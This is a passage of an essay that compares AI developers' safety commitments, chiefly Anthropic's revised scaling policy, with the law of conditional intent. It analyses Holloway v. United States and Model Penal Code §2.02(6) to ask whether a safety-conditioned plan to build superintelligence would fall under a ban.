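The meaning of "safe" has changed as well. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risks from its own models below an acceptable level. It now publishes reports on its models' risks, in which it must explain whether it thinks the models' benefits justify those risks. It also promises to admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risks other companies are already creating. This approach may be reasonable, but it differs from building only if the system is safe, because a developer could go ahead with a system it considers dangerous if it thought the alternative was worse.

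Anthropic's chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who is also on its staff, make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the risks that rivals would create anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Outside experts must review some of the reports and may publish their criticisms, but they have no veto.

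Later revisions in 2026 did little to restore the old condition. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause, but any company can do that, and the old policy had required Anthropic to pause in certain circumstances. Another revision that month let the trustees demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July the company narrowed its definition of a "highly capable" model, so that AI tools that dramatically speed up research would not meet it if overall progress were constant or slowing. Overall, Anthropic had loosened the condition on its own development while accepting more scrutiny of how it decides.

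### The argument over the change

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which people acting separately get a worse result than they could together. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic accepted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

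The argument has some force, since a pause that just hands the lead to a more reckless company may not protect anyone. But every other leading developer can make the same argument. If each will stop only when it is sure the rest will too, perhaps none will ever stop, even if all would prefer to. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors partly addresses this, but it requires strong evidence about *all* the competitors that have such models or soon will.

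Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, denied that the company had abandoned an unconditional promise. In a post written in his own name, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later back out.

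A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong did not accept this. The critic had at most heard from Anthropic's employees that the company would revise the policy as it learned more, which is very different from hearing that the policy depended on every other company adopting one like it. If Anthropic had meant that, the critic argued, it could have said so directly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

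Karnofsky and the critic may both be right. Suppose a man tells his wife that he will not take a job abroad unless she agrees, but adds that he may reconsider if his colleagues start leaving. If he later takes the job without her agreement, he can point to that caveat, but she can fairly say that he made the promise sound firmer than it was. Anthropic likewise left itself a way out, but most readers would still have taken its main commitment to be firm.

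Two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company therefore loosened its condition at about the time when the condition was becoming more likely to matter, though this does not show that it changed the policy to avoid being bound by it.

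### Slowing down in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, though he expected that progress would "still seem fast" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). At the end of the month, six companies signed an agreement with President Trump on "super intelligence", which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's measures might help a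 company notice that a system is dangerous, but they do not commit the company to stopping.

Anthropic took more concrete steps on 30 November, amid what Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) called mounting criticism from the AI safety community. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). And it said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

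The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day waiting period. He had earlier compared developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he ought to stop the car. The waiting period ends after 14 days even if researchers have learned nothing about the model, or have learned something alarming, so it is not a safety condition. The pause on release is closer to one, because its stated purpose is to let safety measures catch up, but it does not stop Anthropic from building.

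In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes Anthropic's work on AI conditional on safety. He considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and partly because he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds in a parenthesis about Anthropic, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

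But Amodei has reversed the burden of proof. The imagined company will not build superintelligence until somebody shows that it is safe, whereas Amodei's company, Anthropic, will continue until it believes that AI cannot be built safely. These policies lead to the same decision if the evidence is clear. If nobody knows whether superintelligence would be safe, the imagined company must wait, while Anthropic may continue, though Amodei wants it to go more slowly.

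### How close any developer comes to "only if proven safe"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that does not build frontier AI, has stated the pure stance most plainly. It has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In reply to OpenAI's view that developers should learn about safety as they go, MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of wiping out humanity, developers "should wait to build it" until they know how to prevent that. The table compares the closest positions that developers have taken.

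| Statement and status | What is conditional | What "safe" means | Who decides | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, founding statement, 2024; online in August 2025 | Perhaps continuing, since safety must stay "ahead" | No definition | Presumably the company | None stated |
| Suleyman for Microsoft, 2025 | Nothing; "controllable" describes the goal | Controllable, aligned and serving humanity | Presumably Microsoft | Does not arise |
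| OpenAI, Charter, 2018; online in June 2026, but not repeated in the 2026 principles | Competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival | OpenAI, case by case | Careless rivals |
| OpenAI, recommendations, November 2025 | Deployment | Robust alignment and control | Not stated | None stated |
| Altman for OpenAI, April 2026 | Continuing, at certain "periods" | Serious problems "sufficiently solved" | OpenAI, working with governments and others | None stated |
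| Pachocki for OpenAI, September 2026 | Further scaling | Confidence in safety | OpenAI, until outside bodies set standards | None stated |
| Anthropic, policy version 2.2, 2025; replaced in February 2026 | Training and deployment | Risks "below acceptable levels" | Anthropic | Could revise if rivals made no similar commitments |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4, July 2026; current in December 2026 | Development and deployment, in limited circumstances | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or precautions that match careful rivals' | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trustees | No duty to delay if a careless rival is close |
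| Amodei for Anthropic, November 2026 | Continuing, unless safe AI comes to seem impossible | Risks that are "very small", though never zero | Anthropic | None stated |

Anthropic's policy between 2023 and February 2026 came closest to a commitment to build superintelligence only if it was safe. It covered training as well as release, named the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, and made a main promise that applied regardless of what other companies did. But Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the condition, and the promise was about catastrophic risk at each new level of capability, not superintelligence as such. A company could keep such a promise at every level and reach superintelligence without ever asking whether anyone should build it.

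Among current statements, Pachocki's is closest in spirit to the imagined company's condition, because he says that OpenAI would hold back its training unilaterally. But he made the promise in an essay, and the words "as needed" give outsiders no way to tell whether OpenAI has broken it. Anthropic's current commitments are much more precise, but they lapse when a careless competitor catches up. Real developers would therefore have a harder time in court than the imagined company. To argue that a safety condition takes their plans outside a ban, they would first have to show that they had placed such a condition on *building* superintelligence and that they meant to keep it even when a rival was about to build it first.

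## Holloway v. United States: when an intention with an "if" is enough

If a developer could prove that it had firmly resolved to build superintelligence only if it was safe, an American prosecutor would probably respond by citing *Holloway v. United States* (1999). In that case, the Supreme Court held that a carjacker can intend to kill or seriously injure a driver even when he would do so only if the driver refused to hand over the car. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the seven-justice majority, and Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas each dissented. None of the three opinions fits the developer neatly, partly because the developer hopes to do what it conditionally intends, while the carjacker hopes never to do so.

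### The carjackings and the trial

In September 1994, a man recruited his son, Vernon Lennon, to steal cars for a "chop shop" in Queens, New York, that dismantled them. Lennon brought in François Holloway and another man, and the three agreed to use a gun. In *Holloway v. U.S.*, the government's brief to the Supreme Court, Waxman, Robinson and colleagues describe three robberies on 14 and 15 October. Each time, Lennon and Holloway followed a car until the driver parked, then Lennon pulled out a revolver and demanded the keys. The first driver, a 69-year-old man, handed over his house keys, and Lennon told him, "I have a gun. I am going to shoot." When the third driver hesitated, Holloway punched him in the face. All three drivers gave up their cars, and Lennon never fired.

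Lennon pleaded guilty and testified at Holloway's trial. He said the plan was to take the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used the gun if any driver had given him "a hard time".

Congress made carjacking a federal crime in 1992, but only if the carjacker possessed a firearm. In 1994 it dropped the firearm requirement to reach robbers who used knives and other weapons, and instead required that the carjacker act "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". The House and Senate agreed on those words in a late compromise, and nobody recorded why. The maximum sentence was 15 years if nobody was badly hurt, 25 years if somebody was, and life imprisonment or death if somebody died.

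The trial judge told the jurors that using a gun merely to frighten a driver was not enough. He then added, over the defence's objection, that intent is sometimes conditional. If Holloway had intended to cause death or serious harm had the drivers refused to give up their cars, the judge said, the government had proved the required intent. The jurors convicted Holloway, and he received 151 months for the carjackings and another 45 years for using a gun in them.

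Holloway argued on appeal that the instruction contradicted the statute. Two of the three appeal judges rejected this, and the third accused them of usurping the authority of Congress. Other federal appeal courts had also disagreed with one another. In 1996 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had said that a "mere conditional intent" to harm a driver who resisted was not enough. Judge Orlofsky (1997) was among those who took the opposite view, writing for the Third Circuit in *United States of America v. Jeffrey Anderson*. The Supreme Court took Holloway's case to settle the disagreement.

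### How the majority reasoned

Stevens began with when jurors must judge the carjacker's intent. The statute punishes someone who *takes* a car with the intent to cause death or serious harm, so they must consider his state of mind when he demands the car or takes control of it. Suppose a man points a gun at a driver, having decided to shoot her if she keeps her keys. If she hands them over a second later, that doesn't change what he intended when he asked for them.

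Holloway's lawyer, Kevin Keating, argued that Congress would have added the words "if necessary" if it had wanted to cover such people. Stevens replied that those words would have let off a carjacker who meant to kill the driver whatever she did, so Congress would also have had to add something like "or even if not necessary". Since the statute mentions neither kind of intent, he took it to cover both. This answers Keating's argument but doesn't establish Stevens's reading, because the statute covers both kinds only if the word "intent", used alone, can mean both, which Scalia denied.

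Stevens also thought that Keating's reading, under which only an unconditional intent counted, would in effect turn the law into one about people who try to kill or injure drivers during a robbery. Congress had written a law about a particular kind of robbery, and the intent requirement describes the robber's state of mind while he commits it.

Stevens next turned to the statute's purpose, which was to deter carjacking. He reasoned that Keating's reading would have excluded most of what Congress obviously meant to prohibit. One justice had made the same point at the hearing in November 1998, telling Keating that people who carjack point guns because they want cars, and that his interpretation would limit the statute to "screwballs, not carjackers" (U.S. Supreme Court transcript, *Francois Holloway v. United States*, 1998).

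Finally, Stevens presumed that Congress knew how courts and scholars had treated conditional intent in the past. The leading case was *People v. Connors*, from 1912, in which armed men confronted members of a rival labour union in Illinois. They threatened to fill the workers full of holes unless they stopped work and took off their overalls. The workers obeyed and nobody fired, but the Illinois Supreme Court upheld convictions for assault with intent to murder. As Waxman and colleagues recount, the court reasoned that a gunman who holds his fire only to give his victim a chance to obey an unlawful demand has already committed the offence. Courts in four other states had endorsed *Connors*, but courts in North Carolina and Ohio had ruled the other way.

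Stevens drew a "core principle" from these cases, from textbooks, and from the Model Penal Code's rule on conditional purposes. A defendant cannot cancel a forbidden intent by requiring the victim to comply with "a condition the defendant has no ...". He also quoted a textbook's version: "An intent to kill, in the alternative, is nevertheless an intent to kill."

The principle has obvious moral appeal. Lennon did not shoot only because three frightened people did what he told them, and it would be strange if their obedience could serve as his friend's defence. But the principle does not explain every case in which courts and scholars have accepted a conditional intent. In *Eby v. State*, a 1972 Indiana case that both Stevens and the government cited, the court upheld a man's burglary conviction because he had broken into a home intending violence if anyone surprised him there. He had not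 demanded anything. One of the textbooks that Stevens cited also gives the example of a thief who takes someone's property and means to give it back if his dying aunt leaves him a fortune. The thief imposes no condition on his victim, who has no influence over the aunt's will. Yet according to the textbook, he is guilty of larceny even if he inherits. So the rule that conditional intentions usually count is broader than the principle about demands, which explains only the cases where someone threatens a victim with a gun.

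### Why a bluff is not enough

A carjacker who threatens to shoot may not intend to. He may be holding a toy pistol, an example Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg raised at the hearing, or a real gun he would never fire. Stevens accepted that a bluff can count as "intimidation", one of the two ways of taking a car that the statute covers, but it is not an intent to cause death or serious harm. If the carjacker got the car without trying to hurt anyone, the government must prove that he would at least have tried to cause such harm if he had needed to.

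This answered another of Keating's objections, that including conditional intent would make the new requirement pointless because almost any carjacker could be described as willing to hurt a driver who resisted. The government's lawyer, Barbara Underwood, replied that Congress had replaced "a dangerous weapon" with "a dangerous state of mind", and that the difference between bluffing and meaning it was a real one for juries. Holloway's lawyer had told the jurors that Holloway only wanted to scare people. They could have acquitted him on that ground, but they did not believe it.

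### Scalia's sea lion and Thomas's narrower objection

Scalia thought Stevens was wrong to divide intent into two kinds, conditional and unconditional. He wrote that one could just as well add a third kind, feigned intent, but nobody thinks that a person who feigns an intent has one. He thought the word "intent" alone no more includes conditional intent than the word "lion" includes a sea lion.

He supported this with three examples of how people talk:

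- If he has definitely decided to spend Christmas in Louisiana, he can say that he "intends" to go. He knows that some act of God might prevent him, but such remote possibilities don't count.
- If he will go only if he gets his usual end-of-year bonus, which he hopes for and which is reasonably likely, "intend" is less precise but still tolerable.
- If a friend is seriously ill, he would not say, "I intend to go to his funeral next week." He would have to add, "if he dies."

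Scalia compares the carjacker to the man with the sick friend. The carjacker has an intent to kill *if the driver resists*, but he hopes the driver won't, and Scalia argues that nobody can seek to accomplish a result he hopes will not happen.

The funeral example is more persuasive about English than about crime. Underwood described a man who enters his former wife's house hoping for a reconciliation but planning to shoot her if she refuses. Courts have convicted such men of burglary, which requires an intent to commit a crime inside. It would be odd to say that the man's hope of reconciliation meant he did not intend to shoot her. At the hearing, a justice, apparently Scalia, accepted that an intruder could be guilty if what he hoped for was virtually impossible. Scalia's written opinion leaves some room for this, since the funeral passage concerns events that are not virtually certain.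 But a man with an even chance of reconciliation seems to intend the shooting in the same way as one with no chance.

Scalia accepted that a word can have a technical meaning in law that it lacks in conversation, but he did not think lawyers had settled on one for "intent." Stevens had cited state cases on both sides, and Scalia found two more, from Mississippi and Alabama, that rejected conditional intent. Even the majority held only that "intent" may include conditional intent, depending on the statute. Scalia thought this would leave judges to guess what Congress wanted in each criminal statute.

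Scalia gave two examples of what might follow if conditional intent were enough. In the first, a man buys a little cocaine and uses all of it himself. When he bought it, he told his wife not to worry about the expense, because he could always resell it in an emergency. Scalia argued that this man would have possessed the drug with intent to distribute it, a much more serious crime than possession. The second example concerns a federal statute against enlisting in the United States with intent to serve in armed hostility against it. A Canadian who joins his own country's army while in the United States intends to fight all of Canada's wars, including any war against the United States, although he neither expects nor wants one.

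The cocaine example is the weaker of the two. Like the husband who keeps his old address book, the man may only be keeping an option open. But the soldier has committed himself to fight if war comes, and Stevens did not explain why the soldier would be innocent. A judge could say that the enlistment statute has a different purpose from the carjacking statute, but Scalia objected to that kind of guesswork.

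Scalia also denied that his reading made the carjacking statute senseless. He thought Congress might well have wanted to single out the most savage robbers, such as those who killed a friend's father after he and his wife had given up their car. The statute provides a penalty for cases in which nobody gets hurt, but he thought this was consistent with his reading because a person who intends to kill doesn't always succeed. If Congress had wanted to reach every armed carjacker, he argued, it could have defined the crime as "carjacking under threat of death or serious bodily injury". He also worried about proof, writing that it is hard enough to find out what a defendant intended, and much harder to find out what he would have done in a situation that he hoped to avoid and perhaps never thought about.

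Scalia's last argument was the rule of lenity, under which judges read a doubtful criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The majority thought the carjacking statute was not doubtful enough, because lenity applies only where judges have tried everything else and can still only guess at its meaning. Scalia replied that the Court had used the rule in similar cases, such as a 1958 decision that a man who wounded two federal officers with a single shotgun blast had committed only one assault under a federal statute. He also feared that prosecutors would use the threat of conditional-intent charges to frighten defendants into pleading guilty.

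Thomas (1999) dissented separately in *François Holloway v. United States*, in a single paragraph and on narrower grounds. The carjacking statute does not define "intent", and federal criminal law, unlike the codes of Delaware, Hawaii and Pennsylvania, has no general provision that includes conditional intent. Thomas accepted that some authority supported Stevens's reading, but he saw no well-established tradition of using "intent" to include conditional intent. Without one, he would not presume that Congress knew of that usage.

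### How federal judges have used Holloway since

Since *Holloway* settled that a conditional intent is enough, defendants in later carjacking appeals have mostly argued about whether the evidence shows one. In *United States v. Kenneth Bailey, Jr.*, for example, Judge Davis (2016) explains why the evidence fell short. Bailey crashed his car while fleeing from police in Durham, North Carolina, then ran up to a stranger's truck and offered to pay for a ride. The driver refused. Bailey climbed in behind him, pressed something "hard and cold" to the driver's neck and told him to drive, though nobody ever saw Bailey with a weapon. The driver thought he was about to die and jumped out, and Bailey took the truck.

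Davis and his colleagues on the Fourth Circuit ordered an acquittal, holding that the evidence showed at most that Bailey had bluffed. The prosecutors pointed out that he had endangered his passengers and many pedestrians by driving recklessly before and after he took the truck. But Davis wrote that Bailey's recklessness, his desperation and the driver's terror did not show that Bailey intended to kill or seriously hurt the driver at the moment he took control of the truck.

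Judges have been more willing to uphold convictions when the carjacker showed a weapon. In *United States of America v. Michael Boyer*, Judge Ambro (2024) upheld the conviction of a man who had shown a driver a BB gun and asked the driver's friend whether he was trying to get shot. The Third Circuit thought this was more than an empty threat because the man could have used the BB gun as a club. A year later, in *United States of America v. Amir Wilson*, Judge Bibas (2025) considered carjackers who had pointed guns at their victims without saying they would shoot. The jurors could still infer that the carjackers would have done serious harm if necessary, whether or not the guns were loaded. In *United States v. Perry*, the Fourth Circuit confirmed that the older, unconditional kind of intent is still enough. A carjacker who means to hurt the driver regardless can be guilty even if the violence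 has nothing to do with getting the car.

These cases are somewhat encouraging for prosecutors of an AI company, because the jurors did not need a confession or an explicit threat. But a training run has many more innocent explanations than a gun at someone's head. And where a ban requires purpose, Bailey's acquittal would help a company that is merely careless about whether its next model is superintelligent.

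### The developer under Scalia's dissent

Scalia's central objection does not protect a developer who hopes to meet its safety condition. Like Scalia in his example of going to Louisiana if he gets his bonus, that developer wants the condition to be met.

At the hearing, a justice distinguished Holloway from a burglar who breaks into a house to steal a television and finds that there isn't one. The justice said the burglar plainly intended to steal, because he hoped to find a television and broke in to take it. A company that trains models in the hope of reaching a safe superintelligence resembles the burglar on the point that mattered most to Scalia, since it also wants the thing it conditionally intends. The comparison isn't perfect, because finding a television, like Donna Elvira's finding Don Giovanni, only makes the act possible.

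Scalia accepts the word "intend" for a conditional plan only when the condition is a hoped-for event that is reasonably likely. This could matter greatly in AI, where people disagree widely about whether anyone will learn to make superintelligence safe. A judge could fairly say that an executive who thinks success probable intends to build it. An executive who puts the chance at one in fifty could say that, in ordinary English, she only hopes to. The optimist would then be in more legal danger than the pessimist, even if both had trained the same models and resolved to stop in the same circumstances. Executives would also have a reason to give lower odds of success in court than they give to investors. These are good reasons to doubt that likelihood should decide whether someone has the intention, though it may still be useful evidence of whether a company has a serious plan.

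Even an optimistic developer could find some help in the dissent. Scalia called the bonus usage "tolerable", not natural, and a judge who shared his views might think that a merely tolerable meaning leaves a criminal statute in doubt. The developer would also have a better claim to lenity than Holloway had. Waxman and colleagues argued for the government that the rule matters most where the defendant's conduct might otherwise seem innocent, and that Holloway, who had helped to rob people at gunpoint, could not claim to be really unsure whether he was doing wrong. Training an AI model is otherwise innocent, so on the government's account the developer is much closer to the people whom the rule protects. Legislators who want a ban to cover conditional purposes would be wise to say so in the statute.

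Scalia's worry about proof is less serious for developers. A carjacker may never have thought about what he would do if a driver fought back, but a developer with a real safety condition has thought about its plans in advance and may have published them. It would be harder to prove that the developer would refuse to build an unsafe system, because it may never have had to choose between such a refusal and its business.

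### The developer under the majority opinion

Stevens's principle about demands does not fit the developer either. A company that says "only if it is safe" is not threatening anyone or asking a victim to give something up, so a prosecutor could not simply quote Stevens's sentence about conditions that a defendant has no right to impose.

The sentence would fit some other conditions better. Suppose a company announces that it will obey a ban only if all its rivals do. It has no right to make its obedience depend on theirs, and a judge could fairly easily extend the principle to it, even though the rivals aren't really its victims. A developer that adds an exception for careless rivals to its safety condition may therefore weaken its position in court.

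The rest of Stevens's reasoning carries over more easily. He focused on the defendant's intent at the moment of the crime, which supports judging a company by its purpose during the training run, even if nobody later solves alignment. If a ban did not mention conditions, a judge could read it to cover both conditional and unconditional purposes, as Stevens read the carjacking law.

Justice Stevens's argument about the statute's purpose might be even stronger against developers than it was against Holloway. If a ban applied only to people who would build superintelligence whatever the danger, it would cover a few fanatics and perhaps none of the large AI companies. A judge who thought Congress had those companies in mind would be reluctant to read the ban so narrowly, for the same reason that seven justices would not confine the carjacking statute to "screwballs".

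But the Court in *Holloway* interpreted only one phrase in one federal statute. Stevens relied on the placement of that phrase, the history of the carjacking law and the kind of robbery that Congress wanted to deter. A judge interpreting a ban on superintelligence would need to look at that ban's own words and history, and a British judge would not have to follow *Holloway*. An American prosecutor would have one advantage that the government lacked in 1998. Thomas doubted that Congress knew of any settled rule about conditional intent when it amended the carjacking statute. If Congress banned superintelligence now, judges could presume that it knew of *Holloway*.

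A more important difference is that the carjacker does harm even when everything goes as he hopes. If the driver gives in, the carjacker gets away with a stolen car, which Stevens, in a footnote, called "the precise evil that Congress wanted to prevent". A developer whose hopes come true builds a safe superintelligence. Stevens did not need to consider a defendant whose condition might remove the harm altogether.

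## When a condition removes the harm the law aims at

Section 2.02(6) of the *Model Penal Code* treats a carjacker who will shoot only if the driver resists the same as one who means to shoot whatever happens. When an offence requires a particular purpose, a conditional purpose is enough unless the condition "negatives", or rules out, "the harm or evil sought to be prevented" by the law. A developer who would build superintelligence only if it proved safe would have to rely on this exception.

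According to Waxman and colleagues, the Code's drafters saw the rule as a restatement of existing law. Thomas noted in his *Holloway* dissent that at least three states, Delaware, Hawaii and Pennsylvania, have enacted versions of it. *Delaware Code Title 11. Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 254. Conditional intention* (FindLaw) makes it "immaterial" that an intention was conditional, with the same exception. The commentary on Hawaii's section, *Conditional intent* (1972), calls the rule "a common sense result" and predicts that the conditions that excuse people "will not be many".

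### A test in four steps

A court could apply the rule like this:

1. Find the purpose that the offence requires.
2. Find the condition that the defendant put on that purpose.
3. Identify the harm that legislators wrote the offence to prevent.
4. Imagine that the condition is met and the defendant goes ahead, and ask whether the harm could still occur.

A conditional purpose is enough for guilt unless the condition rules out the harm the law aims to prevent, in which case the defendant lacks the purpose that the offence requires.

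The rule applies only to offences that require a purpose, though the Code treats phrases such as "with intent" and "designed" as equivalent. To identify a purpose, the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report No. 2* (2017) uses the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's test of whether the defendant would regard himself as having failed if the result did not come about. If the purpose is conditional, we have to suppose that the condition is met, because a carjacker who was prepared to shoot won't think he has failed if he gets the keys without shooting anyone. For a developer, the test is whether it would regard itself as having failed if researchers solved alignment and it still never built superintelligence. A company that only wanted to sell coding assistants could honestly say no.

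A condition also removes the harm only if the person would stop when it isn't met. In *United States v. Huff*, which the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission cites, the court said that assault with intent to rape requires an intent to persist in force "even in the face of" the victim's resistance. A man who would prefer consent but would carry on without it has that intent. Similarly, a developer may prefer a safe superintelligence but be willing to build an unsafe one if a rival is about to overtake it. That developer's intent to build doesn't depend on safety, at least when a rival is close.

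The last step looks at what happens when the condition is met, because otherwise nearly every condition would count as an excuse. The carjacker does not shoot a driver who hands over her keys, but only because his condition for shooting was not met.

### Consent, a borrowed coat and a dying aunt

The Code's commentary, which Waxman and colleagues quote, illustrates the exception with a man who assaults a woman hoping to have sex with her, but only if she consents. He is not guilty of assault with intent to rape, because the harm that offence is meant to prevent is sex without consent, which will not happen if he keeps to his condition.

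The commentary in Hawaii's *Conditional intent* uses a similar example and adds that the man would probably still be guilty of assault. The exception concerns only what he intended to do next, so it does not excuse what he has already done. A developer whose safety condition defeated one charge could still face another if its training runs broke a rule that applied regardless of the developer's purpose.

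A textbook by Wayne LaFave and Austin Scott, which the government also quoted in *Holloway*, gives the example of someone who takes property without knowing whose it is. For instance, a guest might leave a party with a black coat that may be his, planning to check the label at home and return the coat if it belongs to someone else. Larceny, the traditional name for theft, requires an intention to deprive an owner of property permanently. If the guest follows his plan, any other owner will be without the coat only temporarily, which is not enough for larceny.

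In the same textbook, a thief with a dying aunt also plans to return the coat if he inherits her fortune. But whether he inherits has no bearing on who owns the coat. If he keeps it, the owner suffers the loss that larceny law exists to prevent.

A condition that concerns the owner does not always excuse the taker. In *State v. Simonson*, a Minnesota case from 1974, the court held that a person who hides stolen goods and will return them only for a reward intends to deprive the owner of them. The owner can get her goods back by paying, but she shouldn't have to. The guest with the coat would return it to its owner without demanding anything.

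Under each of the excusing conditions, therefore, the person will act only if doing so does not cause the harm. Most criminals have no reason to set such a condition. They worry about alarms, witnesses and whether the goods are worth taking, and a burglar who insists on an empty house is usually trying to avoid being caught. It is also hard to think of a condition that would make an ordinary theft or murder harmless. The Hawaii commentary's prediction is probably right for traditional crimes, but it may be less reliable for a new offence aimed at a technology, where a company might want the product very much and still be anxious to avoid the danger.

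### Does the exception cover more than missing elements?

In the examples of consent and the coat, the condition removes part of what defines the offence. Rape means sex without consent, and larceny means taking somebody else's property. A judge could acquit both men without any special rule, because neither intends to do what the law defines as the offence.

Child would prefer to handle such cases this way. He argues in *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea* that courts have created inconsistency by treating conditional intention as a separate problem, and he cites section 2.02(6) as a source of related problems in America. Under the test he and Hunt propose, we would ask what the man has committed himself to doing and under which conditions. The man who wants sex only with consent has not committed himself to rape under any condition.

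If the exception goes no further than this, it does not help a developer facing a ban on *all* superintelligence, because the developer's safety condition removes no element of the offence. The developer needs the exception to cover conditions that remove only the harm.

The wording of the *Model Penal Code* gives the developer some support. The Code defines "element" at length, and its definition of a "material element" refers separately to the harm or evil that the law seeks to prevent. The drafters could have used "element" if they had wanted to excuse only people whose condition removed one, but they wrote "harm or evil" instead.

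Suppose a statute makes it a crime to carry a blade into a school with intent to cut someone. A nurse at the school carries a scalpel, which she would use only if a child was choking and needed an opening cut in the windpipe. She has a blade and a conditional intention to cut someone, and the statute has no exception for medical treatment. But legislators plainly wanted to prevent attacks, and her condition excludes them. Convicting her would be absurd, and on the wider reading, section 2.02(6) gives a judge a straightforward reason not to.

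However, the nurse might also have a defence of necessity, and the Code's and Hawaii's examples of excusing conditions both concern consent. A developer would therefore be asking a court to take the exception further than its commentators did. The developer's case also differs from the nurse's because the legislators who wrote the school statute presumably never thought about emergency surgery, whereas legislators who banned superintelligence would almost certainly have heard of companies that promised to make it safe.

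### Commitment

Philosophers have looked for a deeper explanation of when a conditional intention should count. Yaffe begins *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea* by pointing out that even everyday distinctions, such as the one between lying and saying something untrue, depend on what a person intends. Klass (2009) explains in *A Conditional Intent to Perform* that Yaffe applies Bratman's planning theory of intention to criminal law. Ferrero draws on the same theory when he says that people who intend something, even conditionally, must prepare to do it.

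Klass uses the theory to explain how conditions inside a plan differ from other reasons for stopping. A café owner who will buy the building next door only if she gets a construction loan treats the loan as an open question, so she plans for both outcomes and is under less pressure to prepare for the purchase. Klass calls getting the loan a foreground condition. The owner would also reconsider if a Starbucks opened across the street, but she assumes that none will, which makes the absence of a Starbucks a background condition.

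Perhaps a conditional intention should count as guilty when it commits a person to as much as an unconditional one would. This fits the carjacker, who has already pointed the gun and made up his mind. It also seems to fit a developer that has bought the chips, hired the researchers and trained the models it would need in any case. A foreground condition usually gives people a reason to hold back from preparing, but this developer has not held back.

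But commitment cannot be the whole explanation. A man who has booked a hotel room hoping a woman will agree to sleep with him has also made preparations, and he has done nothing wrong. We need to know what a person is committed to doing as well as how firmly. According to Klass, Yaffe's line between guilt and innocence does not follow the distinction between foreground and background conditions. The examples from Hawaii support this. A man waiting for consent and a burglar hoping for an empty house both treat their condition as an open question, but only the first has an excuse.

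A case from contract law shows even more clearly that the same kind of intention can count for one purpose and not another. In *Hillcrest Center, Inc. v. Rone*, which Klass discusses, the owner of a commercial building told a tenant she intended to buy the lot next door for parking. She never mentioned that she would buy it only if she found a tenant for another building she wanted to put there. The Alabama Supreme Court upheld a finding of fraud. Her conditional intention did not count as the intention she had professed, although a burglar's conditional intention to steal does count as the intention that a burglary statute forbids.

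These results are consistent. The tenant was relying on the parking, so a hidden condition mattered to him even if the owner was likely to buy. A householder needs protection from people who are prepared to steal, whatever they are waiting for. An AI company that told investors flatly that it would build superintelligence, but told a court that it would do so only if this was safe, could end up in trouble with both.

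### Probability

Katyal (1996), in *Probable Failure of Conditional Purpose*, argues that the Code should not equate conditional purpose with unconditional purpose. The Code punishes attempt, conspiracy and solicitation (asking someone else to commit a crime) at the same grade as the most serious offence the person had in view, however unlikely the plan was to go ahead. Someone whose plan depends on a remote condition can therefore face the same punishment as someone whose plan is certain, and Katyal thinks this comes close to punishing thought instead of action. He also argues that this undermines the Code's division of fault into purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. He wants the Code to take probability into account.

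Katyal has a point about knowledge and recklessness, which both depend on how likely a result seemed, but purpose has never depended on that. A sniper who tries to kill a man a mile away acts with the purpose of killing him even if he expects to miss. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission requires only that a person who desires a result believe it is possible.

Waxman and colleagues also reply by comparing the gunman whose victim gives in with someone who attempts an impossible crime, such as a thief who reaches into an empty pocket. The thief has shown that he is ready to steal, and only luck has kept him from stealing anything. Katyal could answer that the thief has at least made his attempt, while a person with a conditional plan may still be a long way from doing anything. The replies better explain why people with remote conditions can be guilty than why they should receive the same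 sentence.

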